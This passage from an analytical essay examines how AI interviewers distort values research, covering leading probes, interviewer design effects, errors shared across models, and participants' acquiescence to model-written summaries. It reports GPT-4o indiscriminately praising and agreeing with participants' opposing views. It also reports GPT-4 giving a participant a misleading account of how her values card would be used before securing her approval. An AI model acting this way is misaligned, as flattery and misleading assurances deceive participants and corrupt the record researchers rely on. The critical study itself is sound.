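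The result is still a problem for interviews about values, including the Moral Graph trial and Anthropic's interviews, because they depend on asking for the reasons behind a rule or a wish. Asking for an example first may help. If someone has just described how a nurse broke bad news to her mother, it is easier for her to say what the nurse got right than to explain in general why honesty matters.

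### How AI interviewers behave

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice version of GPT-4o interview 15 university students about their use of AI. They gave the model an outline and a short set of instructions, then classified all 428 of its turns. Only 4.9% of the turns were probes for an example or more detail, while 27.1% were bare acknowledgements. They told the model to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns with a question had more than one. Participants often answered only the first question in these turns.

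The figure for probes is a minimum, because the researchers categorised turns with several questions separately. The two coders also had to judge whether a question deepened an answer or moved the interview along, and the researchers didn't calculate how often they agreed. Even so, the model would need to have asked several times as many probes to count as a persistent interviewer.

The model's reactions are more worrying for research on values. In one published excerpt, a student said that companies might use AI to generate data and train new employees. The model called these great examples and added that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes" and improve accuracy, which the student hadn't claimed. It then asked about possible drawbacks. When the student described some, the model said "you're right" and added that the changes could affect how many jobs were needed.

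The model endorsed both a hopeful view and a gloomy one within two turns. An interviewer that agrees with everything may make people surer of whatever they said last, even if it doesn't push everyone in the same direction. That is a problem when the purpose is to learn how people weigh conflicting values. No participant described the comments as disruptive, although one said that the model had "spun its own, I guess, bias".

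Anugraha and colleagues measured leading questions directly. SparkMe, their AI interviewer, uses several cooperating language-model agents to plan and ask questions; they developed it in simulated interviews, mainly with the open-weight model Qwen3-30B. They then randomly assigned 70 workers to SparkMe or to a rival system called MimiTalk for an interview about AI at work. Another language model graded the questions on a scale that the researchers reduced to three classes, with 1 for strongly leading, 2 for mildly leading and 3 for clean. SparkMe averaged 2.958 and MimiTalk 2.973. If *m* is the share of mildly leading questions and *s* the share of strongly leading ones, SparkMe's average means that

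*m* + 2*s* = 3 − 2.958 = 0.042.

The grader put only two of SparkMe's questions in the lowest class, so *s* is close to zero and about 4% of the questions were mildly leading. That is one or two in a 40-question interview.

The low rate is encouraging, but it depends on a grader whose judgements look erratic. One of the MimiTalk questions in the lowest class asked for a recent time when an AI tool had helped to solve a computer problem. That question is harmless if the participant had just said that one did. A question also falls into the lowest class only if the reply itself raises doubt about whose view it expresses. If a participant took up a suggestion fluently, the question would therefore look less leading than it was.

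Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research read 20 of the transcripts and were a little less positive. They rated how well the interviewer avoided leading the participant, on a five-point scale where 3 meant occasional mildly leading wording and 4 meant almost none. SparkMe averaged 3.75 and MimiTalk 4.20, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts rated SparkMe's follow-ups clearly better, but some found its questions long or "highly framed", so better probing may come with more framing.

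In one simulated interview, SparkMe suggested to a language model playing someone in legal work that AI could be a "stress test" for one's own reasoning. The model began its reply by describing AI as a deliberate stress test for the speaker's reasoning. A real lawyer might have rejected the phrase, but an analyst looking for themes could easily credit it to the interviewee, though SparkMe had introduced it.

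Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, relied more on instructions. They interviewed people in Germany about migration, a subject on which a biased interviewer could do serious harm, and analysed the answers of 571 of them. GPT-4o conducted the typed interviews and OpenAI's gpt-realtime the spoken ones. They instructed both models to stay neutral, take no position, listen actively and ask follow-ups that didn't steer people towards an answer. Respondents rated the interviewer's impartiality above the midpoint of the scale, but they couldn't report leading questions they didn't notice. The ratings also come only from people who finished the interview.

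Much in that study depends on the follow-up questions having been neutral. Humanitarian concerns made up 12% of what supporters of the left-wing Die Linke said about migration, but only 1% of what supporters of the right-wing AfD said. Wuttke and colleagues take such differences to show what comes to people's minds. But if the model asked some respondents about the safety of refugees and others about border control, its questions could have produced part of the difference.

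The study also shows that a new model can have different faults from its predecessor. When Wuttke and colleagues tried their instructions with GPT-5, it asked too many probes and let the interviews run far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite fault in their version of GPT-4o. All the interviewing models named here date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates probably don't apply to models from late 2026.

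### Comparison with human interviewers

Human interviewers also ask leading questions, so an AI interviewer should be judged against them. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 students at a Danish university to a human or an AI interviewer for an interview about asking for help with their studies. The human and AI interviewers used the same text chat and interview guide. The AI was OpenHermes 2.5, a small version of the open model Mistral 7B that ran on the researchers' own computer.

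| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity of answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Time to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI collected 65% more text because it asked more than twice as many questions in a similar time. The differences in answer length and specificity could be due to chance, but the sample was small enough that human interviewers could still have an advantage of up to 0.7 points in specificity. Five participants skipped a total of 22 questions, all with the AI. They may have found it easier to refuse a machine or grown tired of its follow-up questions, since seven of the AI's 20 interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions.

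The human interviewers had some training but weren't experts, and they worked by text chat, without tone of voice or facial expression. According to Wuttke and colleagues, earlier research suggests that AI interviewers perform about as well as student interviewers but collect less rich material than experts do. Guven and colleagues told both kinds of interviewer to avoid leading questions but didn't measure whether either followed that instruction. Their experiment therefore measured how much people said to a small model, but not whether the model influenced them more than a person would have.

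### Who, or what, is asking

An interviewer who asks only neutral questions can still influence the answers through personal characteristics such as race and gender. White Americans, for example, have tended to express more liberal views about race to Black interviewers than to white ones. Guven and colleagues cite a 1985 study that found that telephone interviewers' gender affected answers about the economy. Much of this influence comes from social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. People are prone to this when asked about their values, because few want to tell a stranger that they put their own comfort before their parents'.

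A machine has no race or gender, and people may care less about its opinion of them. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a review of the evidence by four authors, three of whom work for the company VKL Research. It reports that people may be more forthcoming about sensitive topics in automated surveys than with a human interviewer. Much of that evidence comes from systems that couldn't hold a conversation. In a study by Rhim and colleagues that the review describes, people disclosed more to a more conversational chatbot but also gave slightly more socially desirable answers. As machines become more like human interviewers, they may therefore influence answers in some of the same ways.

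People may also reveal more to a machine but explain less. Five of the 15 students Zhang and colleagues interviewed said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them. Another "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into every answer. For a record of values, the explanation can matter as much as the admission. If a woman tells a chatbot that she resents caring for her father, she has disclosed something sensitive without explaining whether she values her freedom, fairness between siblings or something else.

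Speaking produces longer answers than typing. In *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews*, Valli (2026) compared 252 AI interviews and found that people who spoke used more than three times as many words as people who typed, and raised 28% more themes. But both groups reported about the same willingness to open up, and 55% of all participants preferred typing, for comfort and privacy. Wuttke and colleagues found that people who spoke used twice as many words, but many more people abandoned the interview if they had to speak. A study that requires speech may therefore collect longer answers from a narrower set of people.

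A voice also gives the machine some of the characteristics it otherwise lacks. Tirumala and colleagues note that the software can choose a different voice for each call, perhaps to suit the respondent's background, and that this may have effects similar to changing the human interviewer. Matching voices to backgrounds might put people at ease, but each group would then speak to a different interviewer, which creates the same problem as rewording the main questions for each group. Using one voice for everybody, or assigning voices at random, avoids this problem.

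When an interview is about AI, the interviewer's characteristic that matters may be that it is a machine. One student in the study by Zhang and colleagues thanked the model but found doing so awkward, because "you're not a you". People who are polite to a chatbot may also soften their criticism of chatbots when one is interviewing them. None of these studies tested for that, but a researcher could do so by giving the same typed questions to people who believe a person is asking and to people who know a model is.

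### An interviewer without a standpoint

Many qualitative researchers reject the idea that an interviewer should try to have no influence. An interviewer's race, gender, beliefs and life history affect what she asks, what she notices and what people tell her. Good researchers examine this influence as they work and describe it publicly so readers can allow for it. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) apply this view to Anthropic Interviewer in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*. A model has no life history to describe and, they argue, cannot reflect on how a participant sees it. Lacking a personal perspective doesn't make it neutral, because it can reproduce the dominant views in its training data and those of the company that built it.

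Readers need to know how the interviewer influenced the record, and the interviewer's self-reflection is only one way to find out. A professor who interviews students can suspect that they hold back because she grades people like them, but she can't repeat the interviews as somebody else. With a language model, researchers can randomly assign participants to different models, instructions or voices and compare the answers. They can also declare the standpoint of the people behind the model. An AI company that uses its own model to interview the public about AI has an obvious interest in the answers, and it can disclose that interest and publish the instructions it gave the model.

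This reply mostly describes what organisations could do, rather than what they have done. Cotter and colleagues point out that Anthropic didn't say what instructions or hypotheses guided the follow-up questions in its 80,508 interviews. Guven and colleagues add that biases specific to one model are hard to detect without access to its training data. Experiments can show that two models obtain different answers, but won't reveal a bias that both share.

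The reply also doesn't address the objection's point about understanding. Cotter and colleagues give the example of someone who grew up poor and finds it easier to talk about debt with a person who did too. Such an interviewer knows what to ask next, and no experiment on wording will give a model that experience. Shared experience matters most in a study of how a few people make sense of their lives. It matters less in a project that measures how many people would put honesty before comfort, but the project would still benefit from having experienced human interviewers conduct some of the interviews and see what the model missed.

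### Restricting and checking follow-ups

The most reliable way to prevent leading probes is to write the probes in advance. The model then only chooses from a list of questions, such as "Can you give me an example?" and "What do you mean by that?", and the software inserts the participant's own words where necessary. Researchers can read the whole list before the study and test it like any other set of questions. They may lose little by using fixed probes, since adaptive follow-ups made answers no richer than fixed ones in the study by Cuevas and colleagues. Guven and colleagues let the model write its own probes, but only about main questions that the researchers had fixed.

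Even with a list, the model can still choose which part of an answer to pursue. In the invented example, it could ask about "frighten" every time and never about "the truth". The software could pick at random among the values that a participant mentions, or the script could require a probe on each of them. Both make the conversation stiffer, and the model must still recognise the values correctly.

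Instructing a model not to praise answers may not be enough, because the model in the study by Zhang and colleagues often broke the rule about asking one question at a time. They suggest praising the participant's effort but not the opinion, so the interviewer could say "Those are great examples" but not agree that AI speeds up learning. This is still too lenient for research on values, because a model may praise examples more often in answers it was trained to favour. A plain "thank you" after every answer is safer, and the software can add it without using the model.

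The drawback is that people may say less to an interviewer that seems indifferent. However, the students in that study disliked the repeated exclamations, and those who praised the model's listening pointed to its paraphrases of what they had said. Paraphrases can encourage people without praising them, but someone may accept an inaccurate one.

A second model can also check each probe before the participant sees it. It can flag specific faults, such as asking more than one question, introducing an idea the participant hasn't mentioned or expressing approval. If the probe fails, the interviewer model writes another or uses one from the fixed list. Zhang and colleagues warn that such checks take time, and long pauses had already confused their participants in spoken interviews. Typed interviews leave more time for checks, since the AI in the Danish experiment answered 36 seconds faster than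 the human interviewers.

Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 draft probes are leading, about the rate in SparkMe's interviews, and that the checker catches 80% of them but also rejects 5% of the clean ones. It then stops 32 leading probes and 48 clean ones. Each false alarm delays the interview by only a few seconds, but eight leading probes still get through. If the checker misses these because it shares the interviewer's assumptions, they may all lead in the same direction. Using a checker from a different developer reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, and only people who label a sample of probes by hand can establish how many the checker misses.

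Checking one probe at a time also can't reveal a pattern of selection, because each question about "frighten" is neutral by itself. To find one, analysts have to compare what participants mentioned with what the model followed up on across many interviews. As with the main questions, they can also give a random share of participants only the fixed probes and compare the values recorded for the two groups.

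## One interviewer for every respondent

A large survey normally employs many human interviewers. SHARE, a European survey of people aged 50 and over, used 1,172 interviewers in 12 countries in 2015. *Effects of interviewers on response to income and wealth items* (Rashidi, 2026) analysed the answers of 41,934 respondents, about 36 per interviewer. All 80,508 people in Anthropic's study spoke to the same interviewer, Claude.

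A human interviewer who reacts warmly to gloomy answers affects a few dozen people, and a colleague may have the opposite habit, but the same habit in Claude can affect every respondent. Survey statisticians have a formula for the resulting loss of precision.

### The design effect

Suppose that each recorded answer is the sum of three numbers:

answer = μ + *b* + *e*

The true mean, μ, is the average answer the population would give to a neutral interviewer. The interviewer effect, *b*, is the amount by which one interviewer raises or lowers every answer she collects. The personal deviation, *e*, covers everything else that makes one person's answer differ from the mean. Some interviewers push answers up and others push them down, so *b* is assumed to average zero across all possible interviewers.

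Let *V* be the total variance of the answers and ρ the share of it that comes from interviewers. Then *b* has variance ρ*V* and *e* has variance (1 − ρ)*V*. If *k* interviewers each talk to *m* people, the sample size *n* is *km*. The average answer contains the average of *k* interviewer effects and the average of *n* personal deviations, so its variance is

ρ*V*/*k* + (1 − ρ)*V*/*n*.

Since 1/*k* equals *m*/*n*, this can be rewritten as

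(*V*/*n*) × [1 + ρ(*m* − 1)].

*V*/*n* would be the variance if every respondent had a different interviewer. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a measure associated with the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent interviews that would be equally precise. Adding interviews reduces the error from personal deviations, but reducing the error from *b* requires more interviewers.

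In human surveys, ρ is usually small. Groves and Magilavy (1986), in *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys*, found that the average ρ in each of nine surveys was between 0.002 and 0.02. But even a small ρ matters when each interviewer conducts many interviews. *The anchoring method*, an article on estimating interviewer effects, gives 0.03 and 35 interviews per interviewer as typical figures. The design effect is then about 2, so 1,000 interviews give about as much precision as 500 would without interviewer effects. The article also describes a very large American telephone survey on health, in which the design effect reached 10 or more for some state averages. Over 1,000 published papers use that survey, and few seem to have accounted for interviewer effects.

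In *Separating Interviewer and Sampling-Point Effects*, Schnell and Kreuter (2005) review earlier research and report that interviewer effects are strongest where interviewers have some freedom, for instance to phrase their own probes. They also expect larger effects when a topic is unfamiliar or people have no settled answer. An AI interview about how chatbots should behave often has all of these features.

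### What 80,508 interviews are worth

Nobody has established ρ for language models, so any calculation has to assume a value. Suppose it is 0.02, the top of the range in the nine telephone surveys. If 400 interviewers had shared Anthropic's 80,508 interviews, each would have spoken to about 201 people. The design effect would be about 5 and the effective sample about 16,000. With a single interviewer, the design effect is

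1 + 0.02 × 80,507 ≈ 1,611,

and the effective sample is about 50.

| Interviewers | Interviews each | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin of error for a share near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,508 | 1 | 1 | 80,508 | ±0.3 points |
| 400 | 201 | 5 | 16,000 | ±0.8 points |
| 10 | 8,051 | 162 | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1 | 80,508 | 1,611 | 50 | ±14 points |

However many people one interviewer talks to, the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ. The first 1,000 interviews count as much as 48 independent ones, and the other 79,508 add only two. The limit would be 500 if ρ were 0.002 and 10 if it were 0.1.

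The figure of 50 applies to averages and percentages. It is calculated as if the interviewer were drawn at random from a pool, and it reflects how much the result might have changed if another interviewer had conducted every interview. The transcripts still contain the experiences of 80,508 people, including rare ones that a sample of 50 would almost certainly miss.

It is also unclear what the pool of possible interviewers should include. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI interviewers that all ran on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, in interviews with 450 people on three topics. One interviewer repeated itself so often that a participant told it, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question". Another asked specific questions about every planned topic and collected the most relevant material. An AI interviewer is therefore a combination of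 a model, its instructions and the surrounding software. The study measured how the interviews went, but not how much the interviewer changed people's stated values.

### Why the error is invisible

With 400 interviewers, analysts can look for interviewer effects in the data. If each interviewer spoke to a random group of people, any variation among the 400 averages beyond what chance would produce must come from the interviewers. A single interviewer produces only one average, so analysts have nothing to compare it with. The usual formula for the margin of error uses only the differences between respondents, so it gives ±0.3 points whether the interviewer's error is zero or ten points.

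Analysts also need several interviewers to study the causes of error. Before fieldwork, SHARE asked its interviewers how many respondents they expected to reveal their income. Rashidi found that interviewers with higher expectations generally got more answers to financial questions, although SHARE hadn't assigned respondents to interviewers at random. Anthropic put its hypotheses in the interviewer's instructions for its test on professionals, but analysts can't tell what effect this had because no comparison group had an interviewer without the hypotheses.

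### When the error cancels

A defender of the single interviewer can reply that many studies only need to compare groups or years. An error that is the same for everybody, such as one caused by a badly worded question, drops out of these comparisons, so one interviewer can even be better than many. SHARE has different interviewers in Italy and Sweden, so a difference between the two countries' results may partly come from the interviewers. Anthropic classed 36% of its participants in Western Europe as negative about AI, compared with 24% in Sub-Saharan Africa. If Claude had made both figures five points too high, the 12-point gap would still be right.

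But *b* can differ between groups even if the interviewer treats everybody identically. People who have thought little about AI are likely to rely more on hints in the questions, so the same leading probe will probably move them further. An interviewer that adapts to each person adds another source of difference. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two regions first say they want help with work, and that half of them would name something more personal if asked why. If the model asks why to 90% of those people in one region and 60% in the other, the recorded share who want help with work is 22% in the first region and 28% in the second, a six-point difference due entirely to how often the model followed up.

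Ivey and colleagues found one reason why a model might press some people harder than others. They also ran their interviewers on participants simulated by a language model, who tended to say when they didn't want to discuss something, which prompted the interviewer to move on. Human participants more often kept quiet and reported their discomfort in the survey afterwards. A model might therefore ask more follow-up questions of people who consider it rude to refuse, and a comparison between countries could reflect this difference in manners.

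### When the model changes

Comparisons over time have a further problem, because the interviewer may change. Guven and colleagues point out that companies update the models they host without announcing it, so part of a sample may have a different interviewer from the rest. They ran a small model on their own computer partly to avoid this.

The German study of views on migration came close to a change of this kind. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the planned fieldwork, and Wuttke and colleagues rejected it after it asked too many probes in pre-tests. If they had switched to it halfway through fieldwork, later respondents would have faced more probes and might have mentioned more worries about migration. Analysts could have mistaken this for a change in public opinion. The researchers also added a second source of participants in mid-October, three weeks after the study began. If they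 had also changed the model then, nobody could have separated the effect of the new model from the difference between the two groups.

Large faults are easy to notice. On the first day of the Danish experiment, the AI repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long off-topic passages. Guven and colleagues discarded the AI's four interviews from that day and revised the system. Analysts would be much less likely to notice if an updated model's responses to complaints were slightly more sympathetic than before.

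Changing the model between interviews matters for organisations that plan to track people's opinions over the years. Anthropic tells participants that it may analyse their answers from several studies together to see how their perspectives change. If a newer version of Claude conducts the later interview, the recorded change combines the person's real change with the difference in how the two versions affect answers.

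The simplest protection is to keep the same model and instructions throughout, using a dated version or a copy on the organisation's own computers. If a change is unavoidable, the organisation can run both versions for a while, assign respondents to them at random and measure the difference, but it must do this before the developer withdraws the old version. A model that never changes may still have a large error, but that error won't look like a trend in people's values.

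### Random assignment to several interviewers

Around 1940, the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis developed a way to detect such errors in crop surveys in Bengal. He divided a sample at random into several parts, which survey researchers call interpenetrating samples, and gave each to a different team. As in a split-ballot experiment, he could then attribute any difference in results beyond sampling error to the teams.

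The method is expensive with human interviewers because they have to travel. For a study of fear of crime in Germany, Schnell and Kreuter had two survey firms send different interviewers to randomly assigned addresses in the same neighbourhoods. On most questions, sharing an interviewer made people's answers more alike than living in the same place did. But one interviewer refused to return to a neighbourhood after somebody stole his hubcaps there, so the firm had to replace him. Ordinary working habits can also undermine random assignment. Interviewers on daytime shifts reach more people without jobs, and survey firms often give the most difficult respondents to their most experienced staff.

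AI interviewers don't travel or work shifts, so software can randomly assign one to each participant at almost no cost. The organisation should vary the model, instructions and persona. A persona is the name, manner or voice that the instructions give a model, such as a brisk researcher or a friendly neighbour. Four models, five sets of instructions and five personas make 100 combinations, so each would conduct about 805 of Anthropic's 80,508 interviews.

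Each model is shared by 25 of these 100 combinations, so they aren't 100 independent interviewers. If most of the error comes from the model, the study is closer to having four interviewers, and with ρ at 0.02 its effective sample size can't exceed 200. Four models are far too few to estimate ρ. Groves and Magilavy found such estimates unstable even with the 30 to 40 interviewers who worked on most of their surveys.

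Using four models can still show whether a finding depends on the interviewer. Each model would conduct about 20,000 interviews. Overall, 19% of respondents hoped for "professional excellence", and the difference between two models' figures for that hope would have a margin of error of only 0.8 points. If the figure for another model had been 25%, the company would have had to publish the range as well as the average.

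An organisation with a fixed budget may therefore learn more by adding interviewers than by adding interviews. Zins and Burgard warn in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes* that survey planners can get this choice wrong if they don't separate interviewer effects from those of the sampling design.

Random assignment doesn't prevent people from dropping out. West and Olson note in *How Much of Interviewer Variance Is Really Nonresponse Error Variance?* that human interviewers may appear to get different answers partly because different people agree to talk to them. An AI that keeps repeating itself may likewise lose its least patient participants. The organisation should therefore assign people before the first question and compare how many finish with each interviewer.

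### Errors that different models share

The formula assumed that *b* averages zero across all possible interviewers, but models from different developers may all bias answers in the same direction, and comparing the models won't reveal a bias they share.

There is good evidence that language models often make the same mistakes on questions with right answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests that this is because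 the models learned from much of the same internet text, were trained on similar human feedback and have similar architectures.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same small open model before and after training on feedback about which of two answers is preferred. This training raised the correlation between the errors of separate copies from 0.56 to 0.80. The paper also applied Kish's formula to groups of models and found that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent models. At the lower correlation it measured between different model families, ten models would be worth about 2.2.

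In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) cautions that models may agree more than expected simply because some questions are harder than others. Quiz errors are only indirect evidence about interviews, since a model can get a country's capital wrong and still ask neutral questions.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) randomly assigned 200 American adults to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed text written by AI. Compared with the readers, all three discussion groups then gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale. Although the models were helping people think rather than interviewing them, the result illustrates how an effect shared by several models can go unnoticed. The three groups differed from one another by at most 0.12 points, so researchers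 who compared only the models could easily have missed the effect.

Rahman and colleagues could detect the common shift because some participants had no conversation with a model. A study of values can detect such a shift by randomly assigning some people to human interviewers and others to a fixed questionnaire written without a model. Both methods have their own errors, but those are less likely to match the errors that language models share.

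## Agreement with summaries the model has written

Many designers have the model state its interpretation of a participant's answer and ask her whether it is right, since only she knows what she meant. This catches mistakes only if she says no when the interpretation is wrong, and survey researchers have known for decades that many people say yes anyway.

### The tendency to say yes

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, give the example of a respondent who agrees that individuals are mainly to blame for crime and also agrees that social conditions are mainly to blame. They describe three possible causes. Some people may agree out of politeness, because contradicting somebody is awkward. People of lower social status may defer to those of higher status. Others may agree to save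 effort, because a plausible statement gives them an acceptable answer without much thought.

Researchers measure acquiescence by asking about a statement and its opposite. If people responded only to the content, the share who agreed with "I enjoy socializing" would equal the share who disagreed with "I don't enjoy socializing". Across ten studies that Krosnick and Presser review, an average of 52% agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Suppose that a share *p* of people really hold the view, and that acquiescence adds the same amount *a* to agreement with either version. Then

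*p* + *a* = 52% and *p* − *a* = 42%,

so *p* is 47% and *a* is 5 points. On these assumptions, asking only about the original statement would have turned a minority view into a majority one. In seven other studies, 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both.

Acquiescence is more common when a question is difficult, when people are tired and when the interview takes place by telephone. It is also more common among people with less formal education and those who care less about making a good impression. The last finding is hard to explain by politeness. Krosnick and Presser conclude that low effort is consistent with all of these findings. If they are right, participants in an AI interview may approve a summary too readily, because they have already answered questions for 10 or 15 minutes when they must decide whether a polished paragraph captures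 what matters to them.

The link between education and acquiescence is less certain than it once seemed. In 2020 the political scientists Hill and Roberts asked some Americans whether claims such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" were true, and asked others about the negated claims. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reanalysed the data and repeated the experiment. Answers to the two versions differed by about 15 points in the original data, 12 points in a new sample from the same survey platform and 5 points in a better panel.

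Hill and Roberts first reported that the least educated people acquiesced most. But their data included 14 people whose education the platform had coded as −3105, and without them, people with postgraduate degrees acquiesced most. This odd result appeared again on the same platform but disappeared in the better panel. Cruz and colleagues blame inattentive and dishonest respondents, some of whom may have invented their degrees. Attention checks didn't fully solve the problem. An organisation that recruits people online therefore has to measure who approves bad summaries, and how often, in its own sample.

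### When a chatbot asks "Is that correct?"

A participant may acquiesce at several points in an AI interview. During the conversation, the model may paraphrase her answer and ask, "Did I get that right?" It may then propose a category for the answer and ask her to confirm it. At the end, it may ask her to approve a draft statement of her values.

NORC's experiment with 1,800 web respondents tested the second of these. In one of its three groups, a chatbot assigned each answer to a category, told the respondent how it had interpreted the answer and asked, "Is that correct?" Barari, Sepulvado and colleagues compared the respondents' confirmations with the judgements of three human coders, who sorted samples of 100 answers per question into the same categories.

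| What the chatbot categorised | Categories that respondents confirmed | Categories that human coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well or badly | 96% | 91% |
| Reasons for that view of the economy | 96% | 67% |
| Main source of news | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

Respondents confirmed nearly all of the chatbot's categories, regardless of how accurate they were. In the row about reasons, which is the closest to an interview about values, the coders rejected about 33 in 100 of the chatbot's categories, while respondents rejected only 4. If the coders were right, respondents accepted at least 29 of the 33 wrong categories.

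The coders weren't always right. A respondent who wrote "everything is a mess" may have been thinking of prices, and would then be correct to confirm "inflation" even though a coder couldn't see it in the text. When the chatbot offered a list, respondents also chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders applied it to between 10% and 40% of answers. That gap could also come partly from vague answers whose meaning was clear to the people who wrote them. The experiment is good evidence of acquiescence, but the difference between the two columns probably overstates it.

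Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the yes/no question with a list in which the chatbot's category is the default or suggested choice. The experiment didn't test this. A list would let people see what else they could have meant, but they could still easily finish by accepting the suggested choice. A list with nothing selected should work better, though it would take a little more reading.

The chatbot was a version of GPT-3. Current models would make fewer mistakes, so people would have fewer wrong categories to accept, but they wouldn't be any more likely to reject the ones that remain. People may even check less carefully if the first few interpretations are good.

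### How a participant approves a values card

Approval is especially important in Moral Graph Elicitation, which used GPT-4 to interview 500 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each values card, so the participant's approval is the main evidence that the card expresses her value and not the model's. After showing her the card, GPT-4 asked whether it accurately reflected what she valued and what changes she would suggest.

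Klingefjord and colleagues published one complete interview, in which the participant began by calling abortion murder and saying that life is sacred to God. GPT-4 asked about her own experience. She recalled that in college she had thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said that her faith had matured since then and that she now thinks of how others would feel. Near the end, GPT-4 asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes to both, repeating its words.

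The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", stated that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It mentioned feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she had not brought up. It left out other people's feelings and the sanctity of life, which had been her main point at the start.

She first approved the card with "Yes exactly", but then objected that it should apply only to Christians, because encouraging people to follow other religions would violate her own. GPT-4 told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, and asked again. She said no. It then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 thanked her for submitting her value. The published transcript shows no revised card.

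GPT-4's assurance doesn't match the purpose of the trial, which was to combine participants' values into a shared target for a model that talks to everybody. So the participant gave her final, conditional approval after hearing a misleading account of how the researchers would use the card. One transcript can't show how often this happened, but Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success because it moved her from an ideological statement to a personal value.

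The Meaning Alignment Institute says on an undated page that the chatbot double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds" or settling on a value that merely sounds good. However, the chatbot can only do this by asking more questions, and a participant who goes along with the summary card may go along with the check too.

Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that values cards are hard to fake, because a card lists what a person pays attention to when making a choice, and only somebody who has lived by a value would know those details. This argument is reasonable when people write their own lists, but weaker when GPT-4 writes them, because agreeing with a plausible detail is much easier than coming up with one. For example, a participant who has never associated her faith with "loyalty and blessing" can still find the phrase agreeable.

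Some participants didn't see a card based on their own interview. If the software classified an existing card as expressing the same value, it showed them that card instead and asked how well it represented what they cared about.

### What the satisfaction figures measure

The trial's two best-known results are that 89.1% of participants felt well represented and that 89% considered the outcome fair. The first comes from a survey after the interview, in which participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5 and a 4 or 5 counted as agreement. One question asked whether the values people had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

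Acquiescence effects averaged about ten points in Krosnick and Presser's review, and an effect of that size would still leave a large majority satisfied. The procedure also scored higher than statement voting. This is stronger evidence, because the voters answered on the same scale and had the same opportunity to acquiesce, so participants probably did find the interview more satisfying.

Participants can be satisfied with a card that is wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people felt equally well represented whether or not their first message had been ideological. The researchers take this as a sign that the procedure identifies the values behind ideological slogans. But the result would be the same if most people approved whatever card they saw. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would need to know how people respond to an inaccurate card.

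In a separate question about fairness, the researchers showed participants their own value between two neighbours in the moral graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position. This suggests that people would accept the result even if their own value didn't win, which matters for legitimacy. But participants judged only the position of one value next to two others, not the whole graph of 85 values.

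An appendix to the paper makes a much stronger claim about the 89%, describing it as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. If people were asked whether the positions were fair, they could have said yes while still thinking their own value was wiser.

### Defending answers they never gave

In some experiments, people have accepted the opposite of their own answers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated general principles and others rated current issues in Sweden, such as government surveillance of e-mail. A slip of paper covered part of the first page. When people turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, leaving their ratings beside a different set of statements, two of which meant the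 opposite of the ones they had rated.

The researchers then asked people to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed to. The experimenter summed up the apparent position with a question beginning "so you do agree that". An AI interviewer says something similar when it checks a paraphrase.

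People failed to correct more than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the position they had rejected minutes earlier. Psychologists call this choice blindness, the failure to notice that an outcome doesn't match one's choice. It was less common among people with stronger opinions about a statement, but even reversals of the most extreme ratings went uncorrected 31% of the time. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better at correcting reversals than others.

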